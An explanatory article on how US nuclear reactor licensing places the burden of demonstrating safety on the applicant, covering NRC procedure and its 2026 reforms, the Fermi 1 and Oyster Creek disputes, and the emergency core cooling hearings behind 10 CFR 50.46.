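# Nuclear reactor licensing and the applicant's duty to demonstrate safety

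## How US reactor licensing works

A company that wants to build and run a nuclear reactor in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that took over civilian reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. The company, which the law calls the applicant, has to show that the plant will be safe enough, without the NRC having to show that it is dangerous. In 2024 the country had 94 power reactors, which supplied nearly a fifth of its electricity, according to *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024), a guide from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced reactors.

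Much of what the applicant has to show follows from the fact that reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down.

### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, a process called fission. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two smaller ones and releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction continues at a steady rate if, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Operators control it with rods that absorb neutrons, and inserting all the rods stops the chain reaction within seconds. All US power reactors are light water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel to make steam. The water also slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to cause fission, so the chain reaction stops if the reactor loses its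 water.

The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat even after the control rods stop the chain reaction (Touran 2011). Engineers call this decay heat. It starts at 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's full power. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Energy Department handbook, gives roughly 7 percent immediately after shutdown, 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. Estimates for the one-hour mark range from about 1 to 2 percent, partly because decay heat depends on how long and at what power the reactor had been running. After the first day the decline slows, and the heat is still significant weeks later.

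These small percentages amount to a lot of heat. A plant that sends out 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its fuel still gives off about 200 megawatts at the moment of shutdown and up to 30 a day later. Thirty megawatts will boil away 40 to 50 tonnes of water an hour. The fuel will heat itself until it melts unless the plant keeps replacing or cooling that water for weeks, usually with pumps that need electricity and valves that have to open.

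Several physical barriers separate the radioactive material from the public. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding. It sits in a thick steel reactor vessel. The vessel and its pipes form a closed circuit for the cooling water. An airtight structure of steel or reinforced concrete, called the containment, surrounds all of this.

These lines of defence are not independent, because loss of cooling can defeat them one after another. Overheated cladding swells and bursts, and it reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen gas and more heat. Molten fuel can melt through the vessel. Steam pressure and burning hydrogen then threaten the containment. This is why loss of cooling is the central danger, and why so much of a licence application is about whether water will reach the fuel.

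The applicant has to demonstrate safety largely on paper, because nobody will deliberately break the main coolant pipe of a finished power station to test how the plant responds. The evidence consists of calculations, tests on components and scaled-down rigs, experience from similar plants, and records of how the parts were made, any of which can be misleading.

### What the law requires

The legal basis for reactor licensing is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 182a, which appears in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, requires the applicant to supply the technical information the Commission thinks necessary to find that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Commission must make this finding before it can properly grant a licence, so it cannot do so if the information is insufficient, even if nobody has identified a defect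 in the design.

Section 182a also requires the applicant to sign the application and, for reactors, to make it under oath or affirmation. The Commission can demand further written statements at any time until the licence expires, so the duty to supply information continues after the licence is granted. The Act does not define "adequate protection". The NRC's working phrase is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and Congress left the NRC and the courts to decide how much assurance is reasonable.

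Under the NRC's *Burden of proof* rule (10 CFR 2.325), "the applicant or the proponent of an order has the burden of proof" unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. A company applying for a licence therefore bears the burden, as do the NRC staff when they want to impose an order on a plant that is already licensed.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely for both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. Suppose an applicant states that an emergency pump will start within thirty seconds of a power failure. The duty to produce evidence means that the applicant has to provide some support for this claim, such as test records. The duty to persuade matters after all the evidence has been presented. If an opposing expert shows that the tests used a different motor, and the judges cannot decide who is right, the party with the duty to persuade loses. The standard of proof is separate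 from both duties and sets how convincing the evidence has to be. A judge might need to think it more likely than not that the pump will start in time, or might need to be nearly certain.

The duty to produce evidence can pass back and forth during a dispute, but the duty to persuade stays with the applicant throughout. An opponent of a reactor has to state a specific objection and give some support for it before the applicant must answer. Who has the duty to persuade makes little difference when the evidence is good enough to settle the question. It matters most when evidence is lacking. A new kind of reactor may have no operating record at all, and because the applicant has the duty to persuade, that lack of knowledge counts against the applicant.

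10 CFR 2.325 applies only to hearings, since only hearings have a presiding officer. The NRC's *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure* define a licensing proceeding as contested when the NRC staff and the applicant are in dispute, or when somebody has petitioned to intervene against the application and the petition is pending or has been granted. Most applications are uncontested, so the applicant's main audience is usually the NRC staff, the engineers and scientists who read the application and write the agency's evaluation of it. They can hold the applicant to its task without relying on 2.325, because they can keep asking questions until they have enough to support the finding that the Act requires, or they can recommend refusal. However, no opponent is present to challenge the applicant's case, so the quality of the review depends heavily on how sceptical the staff are.

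### From first talks to decision

Developers usually start working with the NRC staff long before they apply. In pre-application talks, the developer presents its plans and learns what the staff will want to see. Some of this happens informally, in meetings and white papers. The developer can also submit a topical report on a single subject, such as how it will qualify its fuel or which accidents it will analyse, to get a formal NRC safety finding that it can cite later. About six months before filing, it may also ask for a readiness assessment, in which the staff read the drafts and point out gaps. Lutz and White regard early talks as valuable mainly when the design is mature, which makes sense because the staff's early answers may no longer apply if the design keeps changing.

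The safety analysis report is the core of the application. In its final form, it describes the plant's systems and the reasons for their design, analyses possible accidents, and sets out procedures, staffing, emergency plans and security. The application also includes technical specifications, which set limits on daily operation based on the safety analysis. For example, if the analysis assumes that two pumps are available, the specifications can require the operator to shut down the reactor when one is out of service for too long. Under section 182a, these specifications become part of the licence.

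The applicant does not have to generate all the evidence itself. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's October 2026 announcement of a final rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and War. The applicant must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. In response to 136 comment submissions on the draft rule, the NRC spelled out that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

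The acceptance review comes next and takes about 30 days. The staff check whether the application is complete enough to study, but do not yet judge whether the plant is safe. They can ask for more information or reject the application. If they accept it, they docket it, entering it in the public system as an active case, and give notice of the opportunity for a hearing.

Then the detailed review begins. If the staff cannot reach a conclusion from the information they have, they send the applicant a request for additional information. The request must concern something that is not in the application or earlier correspondence and cannot reasonably be inferred from them. The applicant has to meet its duty to persuade day by day in these exchanges. They can take a long time, especially when the applicant misunderstands what the staff want. The staff can instead audit the applicant's working documents,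 after which the applicant can add to the docket whatever the review needs. The staff record their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. Parallel reviews cover the plant's environmental effects and the applicant's finances.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, then reviews both the applicant's report and the staff's evaluation and writes publicly to the Commission. Congress added this review to the Act in 1957, and under the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code the committee "shall review each application" for a power reactor's construction permit or operating licence. In November 2026 the NRC moved to concentrate the committee's work on safety-significant issues and on technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). An agency cannot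 repeal a statute by regulation, so the committee will presumably still receive each application but spend much less time on the familiar ones. That is sensible if the staff can reliably tell which issues are familiar, but it also removes some of the independent checking from cases where nobody expects surprises.

Two different proceedings are called hearings. The Act requires the first, the mandatory hearing, for a power reactor's construction permit even when nobody objects. Only the staff, the applicant and the Commission take an active part. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes it as traditionally a check near the end of the process. Critics thought the hearing was slow and added little to safety. In July 2024 the Commission voted to replace the oral session with a written one, which it expected to cut the stage from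 about four months to eight weeks. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May 2026, went further. The agency reasoned that the Act requires a hearing but does not prescribe its form or any findings. It therefore dropped the environmental findings that its regulations had required since 1972, and it can now hold the hearing early enough not to delay the licence. The safety requirements stay the same, but a hearing held before the staff finish their work can hardly serve as a check on it.

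The second proceeding is the contested hearing, where the burden of proof works as it does in court. People or groups whose interests the reactor may affect can petition to intervene and list specific objections, which the NRC calls contentions. A licensing board, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions deserve a hearing and then rules on them. The parties can appeal to the Commission.

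In 2026 the NRC also rewrote the timetable for these cases. The board previously waited, in general, for the staff to complete their review before it heard evidence. Under the new rule, summarised in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. Cases run on standard, focused or expedited tracks, and the simplest should end in about six months. Gayed's investor newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026) puts the evidence stage at 3.5 to 4.5 months, down from nine months or longer. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 3 November and covers hearing opportunities that open from early December.

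The NRC's position is that the standards an applicant must meet have not changed. This is true of the duty to persuade, but not of the duty to produce evidence. The NRC's draft rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), proposed that challengers in most cases attach sworn witness statements to their first filing. Contentions filed after a set closing date would have to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. A local group with one part-time expert would need to have its case nearly ready at the outset, when the staff's own safety evaluation might still be months away. Applicants may therefore face fewer challenges.

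At the end of the process, the Commission, which has up to five members, votes on the licence and may attach conditions. If it refuses the licence, the applicant can demand a hearing. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, sets an 18-month limit for a final decision on a new reactor, and most of the 2026 changes implement that order. More changes may follow. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported at the start of July that the agency had proposed a 553-page package of further revisions. The NRC interprets its deadline as one for approving applications that meet the requirements, so a weak application would not be approved just because time ran out. The deadline still puts pressure on anyone who wants to ask further questions.

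### One licence or two

An applicant can go through these steps twice, under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, or once, under the newer Part 52. Under Part 50, the applicant first seeks a construction permit with a preliminary design and a preliminary safety analysis report. When the plant is nearly built, it applies for an operating licence with a final report on the plant as it stands. Under Part 52, the applicant seeks one combined licence for construction and operation before it starts to build. That application contains nearly the same information as a Part 50 application for an operating licence.

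| | Part 50 | Part 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Construction permit, then operating licence | Combined licence |
| Design at first approval | Preliminary | Complete, ideally standardised |
| Full safety demonstration | Near the end of construction | Before construction |
| Main hazard for the applicant | New requirements or legal challenges after the money is spent | Less room to change the design while building |
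| US power reactors operating in 2024 | 92 | 2 |

Part 50 lets a company start building before it has settled every detail of the design, but the company may then have a finished plant and no licence to run it. It is also hard for the regulator to refuse an operating licence to a plant that has already cost billions. The NRC introduced Part 52 to resolve licensing issues earlier. A reactor vendor can have a standard design certified once, which settles most design questions for every later applicant that uses it. A company can also get a site approved before choosing a reactor, and that approval can last up to 20 years.

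Under Part 52, the applicant demonstrates a plant's safety before building it, so the company must later show that what it built matches what the NRC approved. It does this through a list of checks known as ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria). The NRC has drawn up two more licensing routes, Parts 53 and 57, for advanced designs and very small reactors.

### Detailed rules and safety cases

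Whichever route it takes, a US applicant must meet many detailed requirements, and the staff check its submission against an equally detailed review plan. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets broad goals, above all that the operator reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator then writes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the plant is safe enough for its particular use and location. Detailed rules make it easier to predict what will be approved, and easier for an outsider to judge whether it should have been. But they best suit the designs they were written for, which in the US were large light water reactors, and a company can satisfy them one by one without anybody asking whether the whole plant is safe. A safety case has to address that question and adapts better to an unfamiliar design, but it requires a regulator with enough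 expertise to scrutinize a custom-made argument from an operator with a strong interest in approval. The two systems differ only in degree, since the NRC also has general design criteria and British inspectors also work from published principles.

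## How sure the regulator must be: Fermi 1 and Oyster Creek

Whether a regulator uses detailed rules or a safety case, it still needs a standard for how sure it must be before it approves a reactor. US law requires "reasonable assurance", and two disputes did much to define that term. The first, over Fermi 1 near Detroit, was about when the applicant has to provide the assurance, and the second, over Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant with a corroded steel containment, was about how strong the evidence has to be.

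### Building before the proof is complete

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities and equipment manufacturers, applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. Such a reactor does not slow its neutrons down, and those that escape the core turn the surrounding uranium into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. PRDC expected the reactor to make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. The reactor would use liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant.

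The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety was "at best noncommittal" about the design, as the U.S. Supreme Court later put it in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The AEC issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956 anyway, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. To get an operating licence, PRDC would have to submit a final report showing reasonable assurance that the finished design would not endanger the public.

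Three trade unions, representing electrical, car and paper workers, intervened to oppose the permit. After long hearings, the AEC found reasonable assurance in December 1958 that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. When it reaffirmed the decision in May 1959, it added that this finding was "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It also conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It expected experiments, and experience with other fast reactors, to settle the question before PRDC finished building.

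The unions argued that this was too late. The Atomic Energy Act requires a finding of adequate protection for a licence, and it treats a construction permit as a licence for most purposes. They concluded that the AEC had to be satisfied that the reactor could operate safely before construction began.

The unions won in the D.C. Circuit's *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). The court held that a forecast of what science would discover was not a safety finding. It thought the possible harm was so enormous that any doubt about what the Act required, or about what the AEC had found, should be resolved in favor of safety. PRDC put its costs at $44 million, and the court feared that once a company had spent that much, the pressure to let it operate the reactor might be irresistible. The judges also added their own requirement that the AEC have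 "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near so many people.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this in June 1961. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, read the Act as setting out the two-step sequence that Part 50 still follows. The AEC had to make some finding about safe operation before granting a construction permit, but it could wait until the operating licence to make a definitive one. Under its existing regulations, the AEC needed enough information about the general type of reactor to grant a permit, and reasonable assurance about the final design to grant a licence. Brennan thought this sensible in a fast-changing field, where engineers might solve a problem during construction. Congress had also heard about the practice repeatedly without objecting. The majority found no requirement for "compelling reasons" in the Act.

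"Reasonable assurance" can therefore require different amounts of evidence. The AEC had said openly that the degree of assurance it accepted for the construction permit would not be enough for the operating licence.

### Justice Douglas's objection

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. The Act explicitly required a finding of adequate protection only in its section on licence applications, and the section on construction permits had no safety standard of its own. The congressional committee behind the Act had also reported that a company which built according to its permit would have to receive its licence. Douglas concluded that the AEC had to make the safety finding when it issued the permit "or not at all". During the Senate debate, Senator Humphrey had proposed an amendment to prevent construction before the licensing procedures were complete, because he feared the pressure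 of money already spent. He withdrew it after the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. The majority thought this exchange concerned hearings and notices, not safety findings.

Douglas also wrote that once the plant is finished and millions have been invested, the momentum is on the applicant's side, not the public's. This is partly because of the wish to salvage the investment. The regulator's reputation is also at stake, since refusing the licence would mean admitting that it allowed a company to build something useless, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas thought Congress could have chosen a system with that bias but had not.

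The majority answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider PRDC's investment at all. PRDC had gone ahead knowing that it might never get a licence. The unions could contest the operating licence and then go to court again, and the reactor would reach full power only in steps. The Court would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. This is a good answer to the claim that the AEC was entitled to favour a finished plant, but Douglas claimed that it would tend to do so whether or not it was entitled to. A rule against counting sunk costs does little to stop an official from unconsciously reading ambiguous evidence more generously when refusal would be expensive and embarrassing.

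The AEC licensed Fermi 1 to operate in 1963, at first only at very low power. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, fuel in two assemblies overheated and partly melted because a loose zirconium plate had blocked the flow of sodium to them. The plate was one of those the designers had fixed to the bottom of the vessel as an extra precaution in case fuel melted. The accident released no significant radioactivity outside the plant. Fermi 1 ran again from 1970 and closed in 1972.

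The accident is weak evidence that Douglas was right. A definitive finding in 1956 would have rested on a less complete design, and the later, fuller review also failed to prevent the blockage. The AEC's decision to grant the licence does not show that money swayed it, because it would also have granted the licence if the evidence had been good enough. The accident does show that a "definitive" finding can miss a small part in the wrong place. The Part 52 route comes closer to what Douglas wanted, but it is practical only for designs mature enough to analyse, which Fermi 1's was not.

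### A margin of 0.064 inch

Oyster Creek began operating in 1969. Its containment includes a steel shell called the drywell, about 100 feet tall and shaped like an upside-down light bulb, which encloses the reactor and has to hold in the steam if a cooling pipe breaks. Sand originally supported the lower part of the shell from the outside. In the 1980s the owner discovered that water had leaked down from the pool that workers fill above the reactor during refuelling. The sand had held the water against the steel, causing it to corrode. The owner removed the sand, cleaned the steel and coated it with three layers of epoxy.

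In 2005 AmerGen, which by then ran the plant, applied to extend its licence by 20 years from April 2009. Six local and national groups, who called themselves Citizens, challenged its plan for monitoring the shell. AmerGen's application had included no further thickness measurements in the corroded region because, it said, the corrosion had stopped. During the review it first promised one set of ultrasonic measurements, then increased this to a set every ten years, and eventually to a set every four years. At the hearing in September 2007, the question was whether measuring every four years was often enough.

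The main figures come from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2007):

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Original design thickness | 1.154 inches |
| Required average thickness | 0.736 inch |
| Thinnest measured average | 0.800 inch |
| Margin | 0.064 inch (about 1.6 mm) |
| Interval between measurements | 4 years |
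| Most corrosion expected in that interval | 0.014 inch |

The required thickness comes from an analysis of buckling. General Electric engineers had calculated that a shell 0.736 inch thick all round the former sand bed would withstand twice the stress of the worst case. The worst case combines an earthquake, a full refuelling pool and a slight vacuum inside the shell. Separate limits allow small areas to be thinner.

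The measured figure is an average over a patch six inches square. AmerGen's predecessor took more than 1,000 readings to find the thinnest part of each section of the shell, then marked 19 places to measure repeatedly. The lowest average at any of them, in any year, was 0.800 inch. The board calculated the margin as if the whole region were that thin, although most of it was thicker.

To estimate future corrosion, the board started with the fastest rate ever recorded there, 0.039 inch a year, as the opponents had suggested. It assumed water would be present for one month in every two-year refuelling cycle, which reduced the rate to about 0.0015 inch a year. It then added the opponents' figure of 0.002 inch a year for corrosion from the inside. The total was 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch in four years, which is less than a quarter of the margin.

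The calculation is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes only one wet month. Continuous corrosion at the old rate would have used up the margin in about 20 months. The board had reasons for its assumption. The opponents' expert, the corrosion consultant Rudolf Hausler, conceded that the refuelling pool was the only source of the water that had caused the past damage. With the sand gone, new water would also drain to the bottom of the region, where the margin was 0.229 inch, instead of being held against the thinnest steel.

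### More likely than not, or 95 percent confident

The opponents argued that reasonable assurance required 95 percent statistical confidence that the shell was thick enough. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rejected this argument in a footnote because no regulation or earlier decision supported it. AmerGen had to demonstrate reasonable assurance "by a preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary standard in civil cases, which requires showing that a claim is more likely true than not.

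On appeal, the opponents argued that if the applicant had to show only that the shell was more likely than not to meet the limit, a 51 percent chance would be enough, and nobody would call that assurance. They said the board had confused how confident one must be that the shell complies with how convincing the proof of that confidence must be. In their view, a preponderance of the evidence was the right test for the proof, but the Commission still had to decide what level of confidence counted as assurance.

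The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009) that reasonable assurance "is not quantified as equivalent to a 95% (or any other percent) confidence ...". Reasonable assurance rests on sound technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. AmerGen had to show compliance by a preponderance of the evidence. The Commission also noted testimony from AmerGen and the NRC staff that no rule, engineering code or industry practice called for 95 percent confidence intervals in analysing measurements of the kind at issue.

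The practical difference between the two standards depends on how uncertain the measurements are. Suppose the best estimate of the shell's average thickness is 0.800 inch and errors follow the usual bell curve. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically is from the truth. To test with 95 percent confidence whether the average thickness is above 0.736 inch, one subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and checks that the result is still above 0.736 inch. The standard errors below are invented for illustration.

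| Standard error (inch) | Chance that the shell meets the limit | 95 percent lower bound (inch) | More likely than not? | 95 percent confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | over 99.9% | 0.784 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.030 | about 98% | 0.751 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.050 | about 90% | 0.718 | Yes | No |
| 0.100 | about 74% | 0.636 | Yes | No |

The shell passes the first test however imprecise the estimate is, as long as the estimate itself is above the limit. It passes the second only if the standard error is below about 0.039 inch. An applicant who measures badly therefore loses under the 95 percent rule, which gives it a reason to measure better. (Strictly, the confidence level describes how often the method works over many repetitions. Reading it as the chance that this shell complies, as the table does, assumes that there is no other evidence.)

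The real readings suggest that the uncertainty lay in errors shared by a whole year's readings. The thinnest patch averaged 0.800, 0.806, 0.815 and 0.807 inch in 1992, 1994, 1996 and 2006. If the steel did not change over those years and the errors were independent, the 95 percent lower bound for that patch is about 0.80 inch, which easily passes either test. Readings from other patches were less consistent. The lower part of one averaged 0.934 inch in 1994, 0.997 in 1996 and 0.935 in 2006. Corroded steel does not get thicker, so the 1996 figure was probably too high by about 0.06 inch, almost the whole disputed margin. That patch had plenty of metal to spare, but taking more readings of the same kind would not reduce a shared error.

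The larger uncertainty was about steel that nobody had measured. Hausler tried to fill the gaps with contour maps based on readings from outside the shell. The board found the maps unreliable because workers had picked the thinnest spots for those readings and then ground off another 0.1 to 0.2 inch to make a flat surface for the probe. It also ruled that the maps in effect challenged the plant's existing safety limits, which the opponents could not do in a renewal case. It had earlier excluded their objections to AmerGen's statistical methods as too late. The hearing thus never fully tested what a proper 95 percent analysis would have shown.

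The Commission's position is easier to defend as engineering than as an answer to the opponents' argument. Its wording does seem to treat "more likely than not" as the test for compliance. In practice, most of the protection came from earlier assumptions, such as the safety factor of two and treating the whole region as if it were as thin as its worst patch. Engineers often deal with an unknown value by substituting one they believe is worse than the truth. This avoids false precision when the evidence mixes measurements with judgements about coatings and drains, since no one has a meaningful standard error for those judgements. But an outsider cannot easily tell how much assurance the assumptions provide together, or check that they are all as pessimistic as they look. The NRC is familiar with expressing assurance numerically, since it accepts explicit statistical limits in some emergency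 cooling calculations.

One of the board's judges, the nuclear engineer Anthony Baratta, was uneasy about this. He agreed that the shell probably had a safety factor above two, and an independent study by Sandia National Laboratories had put it at 2.15. But large areas had no recent measurements, or none at all, and nobody had analysed the shell in its actual condition. He also recorded that the 0.736 figure came from the early 1990s, when the owner used the lower 95 percent confidence limit of the measurements to project how thin the worst patch would become, and gave the result to General Electric to test. The required thickness was therefore partly a product of the kind of statistics that the opponents wanted.

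### What the 2008 inspection found

AmerGen had promised to complete a detailed three-dimensional analysis of the shell before the extended operating period began. Baratta wanted the analysis to include estimates of the thickness between the measured points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that AmerGen's plan would achieve his aim. It told its staff to examine the results closely but did not make the staff's review a condition of renewal. Some of the analysis could therefore follow the licensing decision, as at Fermi 1, but the Commission held that the evidence it already had was enough to renew Oyster Creek's license.

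In late 2008, a year after the hearing, an inspection tested some of the evidence the board had relied on. Witnesses had described the epoxy as pristine, but inspectors found a broken blister with a six-inch rust stain that was visible in a 2006 video nobody had acted on. A temporary coating meant to keep the refuelling pool from leaking had come loose, and water had reached four of the ten sections of the former sand bed. Workers had left a drain valve closed, and two of the five tubes for detecting leaks were disconnected on the floor.

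The opponents asked the Commission to reopen the case. Because the record was closed by then, they had to show that there was a significant safety issue and that the result would likely be different. The majority refused. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented in part, arguing that the expert testimony had been "optimistic, at best" and that the company should inspect the whole region again in 2010 to show that it could keep its promises. The measurements support the majority's view of the steel, since the plant's owner calculated that corrosion under the blister had removed only 0.0034 inch. Jaczko had the better argument about the monitoring, because the board had accepted a four-year interval partly on the basis that other precautions would keep water out or detect it, and several of those precautions had just failed together.

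The opponents went to court, citing the Fermi 1 ruling to argue that the Commission had never made a definitive safety finding. The Third Circuit rejected the argument and upheld the renewal in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The judges did not take up the demand for 95 percent confidence. They saw their task as checking whether substantial evidence supported the Commission's decision, not reweighing that evidence, and they deferred to the agency on technical questions. Although an applicant must persuade the NRC that its reactor is safe enough, an opponent who goes to court must show that the NRC's judgement was unreasonable or unlawful, which is much harder than showing that the evidence left room for doubt.

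## Design basis accidents: the emergency cooling hearings

Oyster Creek's steel shell had to withstand a worst case, an earthquake with the refuelling pool full. This is an example of a wider method of demonstrating safety. The regulator chooses a list of accidents, known as design basis accidents, and the applicant shows by calculation that the plant would stay within set limits in each. In the method's original form, the applicant does not have to work out how likely the accidents are.

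To draw up the list of design basis accidents, engineers group possible faults by their physical effect, such as a loss of coolant, a loss of flow or a surge in power. From each group they pick the case that places the greatest demand on the safety systems, so that one calculation covers the milder ones. In the analysis they may rely only on safety-related components, which have to meet the strictest quality rules. For US light water reactors, the list has traditionally come from a chapter of the NRC's standard review plan, according to the agency's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

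The accident that did most to shape these plants has never happened at a power reactor. In it, the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, about 30 inches across, breaks completely, and water pours out of both ends.

### The first minutes of a large pipe break

Most US plants are pressurised water reactors, which keep their cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 600 °F. The times below are approximate for this type of plant.

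| Time after the break | In the reactor | Emergency cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 second | Pressure collapses, water flashes to steam and the chain reaction stops | Instruments signal pumps and diesel generators to start |
| 1 to 20 seconds | Most of the coolant escapes, and heat stored in the fuel pellets flows into the cladding | Tanks of water under gas pressure begin to empty into the pipes, without needing electricity |
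| 20 to 40 seconds | The core is almost dry and heats up quickly | Water fills the bottom of the vessel |
| 40 seconds to several minutes | Water climbs the core at an inch or so a second, and the cladding reaches its peak temperature and then cools | Pumps take over from the tanks |
| From about half an hour | Decay heat continues | Pumps collect the spilled water from the containment floor and send it round again |

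The emergency water has to fall through a narrow gap between the vessel wall and the core. In the first half minute, steam rushes up the same gap towards the break and can carry the water out with it. Later, steam produced as water floods the core has to escape through the rest of the circuit, and its back-pressure slows the rising water.

Analysts divide the reactor into many small volumes and have a computer track the mass, momentum and energy in each, a fraction of a second at a time. For a short length of cladding, the heat balance is roughly

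*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *q*(fuel) + *q*(reaction) − *hA*(*T* − *T*(coolant))

Here *T* is the cladding temperature, *C* its heat capacity and *A* its surface area. The two *q* terms are the heat arriving from the pellets and the heat from the reaction between hot cladding and steam. The difficult term is *h*, which measures how well the surroundings carry heat away. It can be hundreds of times larger in water than in steam, so calculating the temperature requires knowing where the water is.

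### The Idaho tests

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho simulated a pipe break on a small rig called Semiscale. It had an electrically heated core nine inches long and a single cooling loop. When they injected emergency water, steam pressure held it back, and about 90 percent of it left through the break without reaching the core. The computer programs of the time had not predicted this.

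The AEC and the reactor manufacturers replied that the Semiscale rig was too unlike a power station for the result to carry over. A real plant has several loops, and a small vessel has far more hot metal for each gallon of water, so steam has a stronger effect. The objection was reasonable, but it also meant that applicants couldn't use Semiscale to show that emergency cooling would work, and nobody had run a larger test. The AEC had been planning one, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s, but it was years behind schedule.

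In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300 °F and required analysts to assume that water injected during the initial escape of coolant was lost. Opponents attacked the criteria in one licensing case after another, so the AEC moved the dispute into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The hearing ran into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

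The main challengers were about 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied their technical case, mainly through the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford. Their best evidence came from the government's own experts. Two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had written in June 1971 that nobody could define the performance of emergency cooling with enough assurance to give a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified that he had doubts and named more than two dozen colleagues who shared some of them. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

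These people thought the evidence could not show whether emergency cooling would work, though few thought it would fail. That doubt matters a great deal when the applicant has to demonstrate safety. The manufacturers answered that their calculations contained so many pessimistic assumptions that, even allowing for the remaining errors, the core would not melt. The AEC broadly accepted that approach in December 1973, but made the assumptions harsher and tightened the limits.

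### The limits in the rule

The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from January 1974. Its current text appears in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant must analyse breaks of different sizes and in different places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, and show that:

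- the cladding never gets hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C);
- oxidation consumes no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the hydrogen produced is no more than 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool;
- the system can go on removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

The temperature and oxidation limits are meant to keep the cladding from shattering. Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, takes oxygen from steam and turns brittle, and a brittle tube may break up when cold water hits it. At Oak Ridge, David Hobson crushed rings of cladding after exposing them to steam. Rings heated to 2,400 °F were more brittle than their oxidation alone would suggest, and this helped lower the limit from 2,300 to 2,200 °F. The reaction also releases heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter,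 so a core well above the limit can start to heat itself faster than steam can cool it.

Cladding is typically a little under 0.6 millimetres thick, so the oxidation limit allows a loss of about 0.1 millimetres. In a core with 20 tonnes of zirconium around its fuel, a complete reaction would produce nearly 900 kilograms of hydrogen, of which the rule allows about 9 kilograms.

The duty to demonstrate safety continues after licensing. Under the eCFR, a company that finds an error in its model must estimate the effect. If the calculated peak temperature changes by more than 50 °F, the company has 30 days to report it and to propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. A 50 °F change can be a large part of the safety margin. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the calculated peak for the worst break was 2,110 °F in 2007, 90 °F below the limit.

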